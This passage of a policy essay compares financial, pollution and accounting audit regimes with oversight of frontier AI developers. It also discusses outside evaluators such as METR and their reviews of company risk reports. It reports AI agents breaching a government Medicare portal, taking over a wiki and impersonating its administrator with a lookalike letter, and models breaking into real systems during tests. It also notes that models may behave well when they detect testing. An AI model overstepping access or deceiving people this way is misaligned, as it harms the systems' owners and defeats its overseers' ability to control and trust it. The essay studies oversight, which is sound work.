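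More examinations do not by themselves prove that FINRA prevents more misconduct. The closest evidence comes from a change in supervision that did not involve FINRA. In 2012 a federal law moved investment advisers with $25 million to $100 million under management from the SEC to state regulators, except in New York and Wyoming. The advisers' legal duties stayed the same. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) used customer complaints from 2009 to 2014 to compare 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed under the SEC.

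In an average year, about 1.07 percent of individual advisers received a complaint. After the change, the rate at the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the firms that stayed, or about 30 to 40 percent of the average. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources, at firms farther from the regulator's office, and among advisers who already had complaints.

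The law used firm size to determine which advisers moved from the SEC to state regulators, so the firms did not choose their regulator. Complaints rose most where regulators were weak, which suggests that the increase did not come from good regulators encouraging customers to complain. The size of the effect is less certain, because the SEC had fewer advisers to watch after the change and may have supervised the remaining firms better.

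The study compares two public regulators, so it isn't evidence about whether a private body works better than a public one. FINRA also continued to oversee about 87 percent of individual investment advisers, because they were brokers too. The study does show that supervision can matter a great deal even when the rules don't change. A well-funded supervisor of either kind, SRO or public agency, might therefore protect the public better than a poorly funded one of the other kind.

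### What FINRA does with its findings

FINRA rarely expels a firm. Its sanctions fall mostly on individuals, as FINRA's own figures show.

| Year | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended | Restitution ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 375 | $25.2 million |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 386 | $47.0 million |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 328 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 257 | $7.5 million |
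| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 354 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 235 | $17.1 million |

In 2025 FINRA barred about one registered person in 3,400. It also issued $74.2 million in fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. One case against the brokerage Robinhood accounted for $26 million. Without it, fines would have fallen 15 percent from 2024, according to a law firm's analysis in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. The law firm counted 431 disciplinary actions, 22 percent fewer than the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

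Fewer cases could mean better conduct, weaker enforcement or more informal settlements. FINRA says it resolves many investigations without formal discipline, and in 2025 it expanded a program that lets firms fix possible problems early. The SEC's enforcement also declined that year. Both declines fit DeMarzo and colleagues' model, which predicts that an SRO will enforce its rules less strictly when the government becomes less likely to act. But FINRA's cases had been declining for several years, so the SEC's decline in 2025 can't be the whole explanation.

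In 2025 FINRA returned $150 million in fees to its members, about twice what it fined them. The rebates were not improper, because FINRA aims to break even over time and heavy trading had brought in more fees than it expected. Still, it could have spent some of the money on examiners. Instead it offered staff buyouts and planned to cut its operating budget by roughly 10 percent in 2026.

### What finance has that frontier AI lacks

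When FINRA expels one of 3,200 brokerages, customers can move their accounts, with little effect on the market. Shutting out one of a dozen frontier developers could disrupt millions of users and wipe out investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An equivalent body for AI would hesitate to do that, and the company would fight it in court. Frontier developers also don't hold a general license that a regulator could revoke, though a law like the one Thomas wants would in effect create one by requiring every model to pass tests.

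FINRA avoids this problem by punishing individuals, and a proposal by Thomas could let an AI body do the same. Each company would appoint "safety officers" to sign off on its evaluations, and they might need a license from the SRO. An officer who approved a misleading evaluation could then lose their career, even if no one was willing to suspend the company. The evidence on rehiring suggests that the ban would have to apply at every developer and to every job involving safety decisions. It would also have to cover executives who pressured the officer, because otherwise the company could appoint a replacement who would give in to the pressure.

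Small violations are common in finance, so regulators get practice and researchers get enough data. Charoenwong and colleagues could detect a change of about a third because their sample included almost 90,000 people, several hundred of whom received complaints each year. If a dozen AI companies each had a 1 percent chance of a serious violation in a year, there would be about one serious violation every eight years. If a new monitor cut that rate in half, it would take decades of results to detect the change. An AI body would have to judge itself by more frequent events, such as skipped tests, late incident reports and safeguards that failed during a drill.

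Financial regulators also hear from victims. FINRA received about 15,000 complaints from investors in 2025, and client complaints preceded 60 percent of the regulatory actions in Charoenwong and colleagues' sample. An investor who has lost money can usually see the loss on a statement and knows which broker to blame. No one gets a similar notice when a model comes close to helping someone build a biological weapon. Employees are the most likely people to notice, as one did at Stanford Financial, so an AI body would depend heavily on whistleblowers and on its own staff taking them seriously.

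American financial regulators have also been able to learn from disasters. Congress strengthened the SEC after brokers failed, the SEC reformed the NASD after the Nasdaq scandal, and FINRA created its fraud office after Stanford and Madoff. Investors lost heavily, but the financial system survived each time. A body meant to prevent an AI catastrophe can't count on a second chance, so it would need strong powers and a strict supervisor from the start.

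An organization with few members could at least afford permanent examiners. A tenth of FINRA's annual spending, divided among a dozen companies, would be about $14 million each. That is more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expect their most demanding audits to cost.

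## Who chooses and pays the monitor

Brokers' fees fund FINRA, but no broker can choose its own examiner or replace one who is too strict. In many other schemes, companies can choose and replace their monitors, as they could with TRUSTe and will be able to with AI auditors in Illinois. An experiment with polluting factories in India measured how often auditors are lenient with the clients who hire them, and what changes when someone else hires the auditors.

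### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to be audited every year. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to conduct audits.

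*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly choose about half of 473 plants for a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit. Engineering colleges re-tested a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

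Late in the experiment, the colleges also re-tested some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditor's reading just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: re-test just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the particle limit, but the re-tests found that 59 percent were. The auditors seem to have favored numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though some auditors still understated their readings.

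Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Capping the most extreme readings lowers that estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

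The plants furthest over the limit had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10 percent of its actions against plants that exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits changed plants' behavior where the regulator was willing to act on them. An honest audit of an AI company might change little if the worst consequence is a $1 million fine.

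Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomized. The changes also depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-tested the readings, and re-testing would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients.

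The bonus rewarded accuracy, not the number of violations found, so it avoided the flaw that Bova and colleagues found in bounties.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. But Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost only $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water.

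### What factory inspectors report

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labor, blocked fire exits and other violations. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory over time. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

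| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added fewer. Teams with more training in auditing reported more too, and a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses instead of two would report about one more violation per audit. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

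Nobody re-tested these factories, so the study cannot show which reports were accurate. A team that reports more violations might just be fussier. But the audit company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send certain kinds of auditors to the worst factories.

The effect of who pays is much smaller here than the effect of the whole package in Gujarat, possibly because the brands usually decided who would pay and which factories to audit. A factory that paid for its audit therefore could not easily switch to a more lenient auditor. If so, letting a company choose its auditor may corrupt audits more than having it pay for them. Two studies in such different industries can't settle this, but people drafting AI laws should not assume that changing who pays is enough.

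### Public inspection of company auditors

American companies also hire the auditors who check their accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect these auditors. The act made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring them, as the PCAOB's *Which Way Next?* explains.

Audit firms used to review one another. A firm with publicly traded clients needed a review every three years and could choose its reviewer. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) covers 1,001 reviews, and in 914 of them one audit firm reviewed another. In December 2001 Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron.

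Audit firms chose their own reviewers, and *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that a firm was significantly more likely to replace its reviewer after an unfavorable opinion. The paper also notes that the profession's main association stopped funding the board that oversaw the reviews after a dispute about how much authority the board had.

Clients still learned something from the reviews. Hilary and Lennox found that audit firms gained 3.5 percent more clients in the year after a clean opinion and lost 6.8 percent after one of the two worst grades. Clients reacted only after the opinion appeared, and mainly to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. Reviewers rarely gave bad grades, which may be why clients took the bad grades seriously.

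The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who cannot be current employees of audit firms. Public companies fund its work through fees proportional to their market value. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. Like the re-testing in Gujarat, the reform has a public body check a sample of the audits, but companies still hire and pay the auditors.

Inspections seem to improve audits. The best comparison is between foreign auditors the PCAOB can inspect and those it can't because their governments have barred it, even when their clients sell shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection did better work. They were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. This held whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.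 Countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied clients that do not sell shares in the United States, across 55 countries. Their audits also improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, beyond any effect of expecting an inspection. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices in the United States responded more strongly to surprising earnings reports once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more.

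The PCAOB's inspection reports were less useful to clients than the old peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman found that an audit firm's market share did not respond to the number of failings in its PCAOB report. The peer reviews gave each firm an overall grade and described weaknesses in its quality control. The PCAOB gives no grade, and the law keeps those weaknesses secret if the firm fixes them within a year. Many firms, especially those with bad reviews, also left the peer review program once the PCAOB arrived. Lennox and Pittman conclude that the public knew less about audit firms under the new system.

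This finding is compatible with Lamoreaux's, since a private warning can make an auditor work harder even if nobody else learns which auditor to avoid. People other than clients also read the public reports. University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research showing that reports of deficiencies lead to more lawsuits against auditors, which gives auditors another reason to be careful.

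### How the inspected firm can fight back

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. From 2015 to 2017 its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then reviewed some of the listed audits and revised the paperwork after the audits were finished. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

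KPMG could not choose or pay its inspectors, but it could offer them jobs. An AI developer could do the same and offer much higher salaries. The secret tests that Hassabis wants would be very useful to a company that learned them in advance.

Political pressure is another danger. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. In August 2026 the board published much better results for the four largest audit firms. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8 percent of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 26 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37 percent to 28 percent and then to 5 percent.

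In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, asks whether the firms improved or the regulator became more lenient. The results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the earlier trend would have led to a rate of about 14 to 17 percent. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then before the SEC, all in secret. Kramer has no direct evidence that either body removed findings, and the firms had been improving for years. But the board did not publish a study to explain the sudden improvement, although it had published one about a smaller improvement the year before.

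The PCAOB is still changing. In June, its new chair set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By late August, the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November, it created five specialist enforcement units, so it has not given up on punishing misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). But the people best able to judge whether inspections have become lenient are bound by secrecy.

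### Rules for an AI monitor

The most valuable change for frontier AI would probably be to stop developers from choosing and firing their auditors. A public authority could instead pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified auditors with no conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company.

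A common fund should pay for the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, so a dozen developers would need at least $12 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $2.4 million. The law should fix the contributions, because an industry association can cut off funding to a monitor that annoys it, as the accountants' association did. The fund would also end auditors' reliance on single clients for a large share of their income. It has to pay enough to cover the work, since an audit bought for a fifth of the usual price is probably not thorough.

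Re-testing an AI model should be easier in one respect than re-testing pollution in Gujarat, because pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can save the exact version of a model that the auditor tested. A second team could then repeat some of the tests without warning the first. If the second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, it may just be better at drawing out what the model can do, so the authority should look for a pattern of misses before it punishes anyone. The authority could also plant a problem, such as a missing safety record, and see whether the auditor reports it.

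The case for rotating auditors is weaker. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years with a plant, and audits there were still corrupt. Short and colleagues found only a 4 percent drop in reported violations when an auditor returned. A new auditor might need months to understand an AI developer's systems, so it would be sensible to replace individual auditors gradually and let the organization stay longer.

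Auditors should publish an overall grade and the main weaknesses in the developer's safety procedures, which the PCAOB leaves out of its published reports. They would have to withhold details that could help an attacker. They should also disclose how many findings they or their supervisor dropped between the draft and the final report, and why. The PCAOB doesn't disclose this, so Kramer has to guess.

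### Too few evaluators

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the experiment, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. By contrast, only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model for its most dangerous abilities. If three qualified, a developer would have a good idea which one to expect, and the authority would lose a third of its auditors by removing one.

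These organizations depend on the companies for more than fees. METR, for instance, has traditionally refused payment for its evaluations but has relied on developers for model access and free computing credits. An evaluator that needs model access for its other research has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if a common fund pays for the audit. A law could guarantee access for the audit and forbid developers from cutting off an evaluator's other access because of an unfavorable report.

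Strict rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse. Barring auditors from working for a developer for two years after they audit it would make leaks like KPMG's less likely, but it would put off many of the people a monitor needs. Higher pay from the common fund could offset some of this effect.

The fund could also start training auditors before the Illinois requirement takes effect. Results from Short and colleagues suggest that practical courses help more than advanced degrees, so some recruits could come from cybersecurity or financial auditing.

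## Whether outsiders can check a frontier AI safety commitment

Even auditors whom the developers neither choose nor pay could check a commitment only if it were precise enough and they had enough access. So far, most outsiders have had to rely on what the developers publish.

### The record so far

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had by then signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

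The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, but the public then cannot tell that company from a careless one.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Twenty companies had signed by early 2025, and 12 had a framework by May. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, kept a public tracker. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish one until August.

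Other disputes have been about what a commitment meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that the first release had been experimental and that it was keeping its commitments.

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their own frameworks. OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating called for safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that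 could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe this one could. Outsiders had only the public text, so they could not check whether this was what OpenAI had meant by it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much clearer failure. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' chats. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this itself in August, but nobody could have noticed it from the company's public documents during those eleven months.

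### What self-reporting misses

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. According to the magazine Information Age, nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay like this may mean that the company did not notice the breach, or that it noticed and kept quiet. A regulator would want to respond very differently to each, but would need the company's internal logs and messages to know which had happened. Reporting deadlines do not solve this problem. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that checks less carefully has fewer incidents to report. A data breach that injures nobody may also fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

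OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. In May they impersonated one of its administrators by using a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e". The story became public in September, and Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months.

A company that wants to report every incident can still miss some. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in the first search, and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's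 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, because it had to prepare material for METR. This is among the best evidence from the AI industry that outside scrutiny helps, but it is only one case, and Anthropic might have come across the transcripts some other way. Discovering a problem is also easier than getting a company to delay a model.

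### How a compliance review would work

A compliance review is a more systematic way to check. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could conduct one. The four largest accounting firms have the most experience conducting such reviews and handling secret material, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know the models but had not reviewed compliance before. Homewood and colleagues would therefore combine the two if the company can afford it. They also say the accounting firms have a strong reputation, though KPMG's theft of its inspector's plans suggests that reputation does not guarantee honest conduct.

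The value of a review depends mostly on the evidence that the reviewer can see.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, published reports | Whether anyone does what the documents describe |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, system documents | Whether staff follow the procedure when they are busy |
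| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching a process from start to finish | Whether staff are holding something back |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the reviewer has the skill and computing power to use it |

A reviewer with only structural evidence would probably have missed the contractor chats. Someone had to look at whether the classifiers were running.

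The reviewer also has to turn the framework into something measurable. Some commitments are so loose that almost any conduct would satisfy them. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it expected its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially". One remedy is a list of controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give an example for keeping a safety case (the written argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, with controls that include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. Such a list makes the review more consistent, but a company could have every control in place and still rely on an argument that a new attack had refuted. The chemical industry's auditors had the same problem when they certified management systems instead of emissions.

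Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for a review. In the least ambitious version, an accounting firm reads structural documents, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays anything, which would tell the public almost nothing. In the most ambitious version, the reviewer sees all four kinds of evidence, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. But the company would choose those areas in advance and could decide which findings it agreed with, so it could complete the whole process without letting an outsider stop a release.

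Reviews also take staff time, because managers must negotiate the terms, lawyers must check what the reviewer may see, and engineers must sit for interviews. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because their shares will be worth more if the model ships on time. The company may worry that a written finding will later help someone prove negligence in court.

The security risk is probably the most serious drawback of outside review. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies from 2000 to 2020. METR (2026) reported in August that it had had two near misses. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Companies can reduce the risk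 by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive files in a reading room.

### Evaluators inside the company

Letting evaluators work inside the developer's offices can make it safer to show them secret material, because it need not leave the building. It also lets them examine how the company uses its own models. Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts at these "embedded assessments", which were useful but small.

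In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much to read that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

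Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously and to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators would see whatever a comparable employee could see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it merely disliked, and serious concerns would go to its board or another oversight body. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is such a body and may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

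Anthropic has since partly done this. In October it gave six METR staff members company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

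*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is also a possible adviser to SAFA, which Anthropic is helping to plan.

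These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they do not show that its findings are wrong, and some have been unwelcome to Anthropic. In the spring, for example, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

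### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those with harmful aims their developer did not intend, as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack the ability to do great harm in secret and are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that show up in all kinds of situations. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong.

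Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the most thorough public response in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the new access, and called their review relatively lightweight.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

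So METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. Those doubts matter for the next model, because progress will undermine the part of the argument that relies on limited capability. Limited capability is also hard to establish. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on the wider trend and a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

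Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto can distort the public record even if the company rarely uses it, because readers never see a blocked review.

In November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

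| METR's work on Anthropic, 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, test of Mythos 5.1 | The model for ten business days, plus benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit |
| October, misalignment review | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did not |
| November, research speed | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

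METR (2026) did the September work without pay. The November case suggests that better access may give the public a better-informed verdict but less of the evidence behind it. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But readers have to trust METR, and it would be safer if a government body could read the full version. A review can also limit a single company's influence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and none had the right to approve the report on the industry as a whole.

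The November work still revealed information that outsiders could not have learned from public documents. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Its private central estimate was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

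### Three questions for a monitor

A monitor may be asked to check whether a company followed its procedure, whether the procedure is good enough, or whether the model is safe. A headline that a company "passed its audit" could refer to any of these. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test case because it promises tests of a model's abilities and alignment, "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

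A monitor can easily confirm that Anthropic followed this procedure for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, because METR tested both. But it is hard to see how Anthropic could have broken the promise, since it could have invited nobody and said that outside tests were not appropriate. If the promise were instead to give an outside evaluator four weeks with every new model before release, a monitor could find a breach by comparing the date access began with the release date.

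Judging whether the procedure is adequate takes expertise. Ten business days and a set of benchmark scores from the developer seem like little for a model that may be among the most capable in the world, and METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 supports that view. Anthropic could reply that METR was only one of many sources of evidence. Because there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough, a monitor could publish a well-argued opinion but would struggle to declare a violation.

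Monitors cannot yet certify that a frontier model is safe. They can report what they tested, what they found, and how likely they would have been to notice a problem. METR's October review covered roughly these three things, and the last was the most worrying. A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and a safeguard that works today may fail if someone finds a new way around it.

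The procedural question is important even though it is the easiest to answer. The bioweapon classifiers were off for eleven months, and a monitor could have discovered that without settling any deep question about AI. An accredited monitor could probably do the most good at first by making simple checks like this. However, the public or a court might mistake a clean procedural report for proof of safety.

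### When the company can rewrite the promise

Anthropic's August risk report begins by listing changes made to the underlying policy since the previous report. Anthropic had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with its rules on redaction and review. Such changes make it harder to tell whether a company has kept its commitments over time, though they are not evidence of bad faith, since new thresholds may be clearer or stricter than the old ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

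In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objected that the company had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on internal use of models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the reply from Amodei, who defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53.

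Amodei has a point about flexibility, because some of what a company writes about frontier AI will be out of date within a year. But if a company keeps its ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy and puts modest ones in the document it files under the law, a state can enforce only the modest ones. A monitor should therefore say which document it checked.

A reviewer should judge each of a company's decisions by the version of the commitment in force on the day of the decision, so the company has to keep and date every version. Suppose a company promises in January to give outside testers four weeks with each new model, gives them one week in June, and changes the promise to one week in September. A reviewer who arrives in December and reads only the current version would not see that the company broke its promise in June.

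California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state cannot reject the change, whereas a European authority could reject a change to a GDPR code. Without any new law, a company could accept a milder limit than a regulator's veto by waiting 60 days before loosening a rule and letting its outside evaluator publish an opinion in the meantime. Stricter rules could take effect at once. If the company could not wait to loosen a rule, it could do so immediately, as long as it announced the exception and explained why.

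## Whether a private body can lawfully bind AI companies, and whom it would favour

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body over companies that never agreed to obey it. These limits would hardly affect SAFA, which companies would join by choice, but would shape the mandatory organization that Thomas wants. Separately, antitrust law may stop rivals from agreeing on safety limits at all unless Congress makes an exception.

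### The agency must have the final say

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a federal agency regulate only if the agency stays in charge. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a program in which a nonprofit helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) distribute subsidies. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), a Supreme Court filing for the US government, stresses that the nonprofit must follow the FCC's rules and that anyone it harms can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh.

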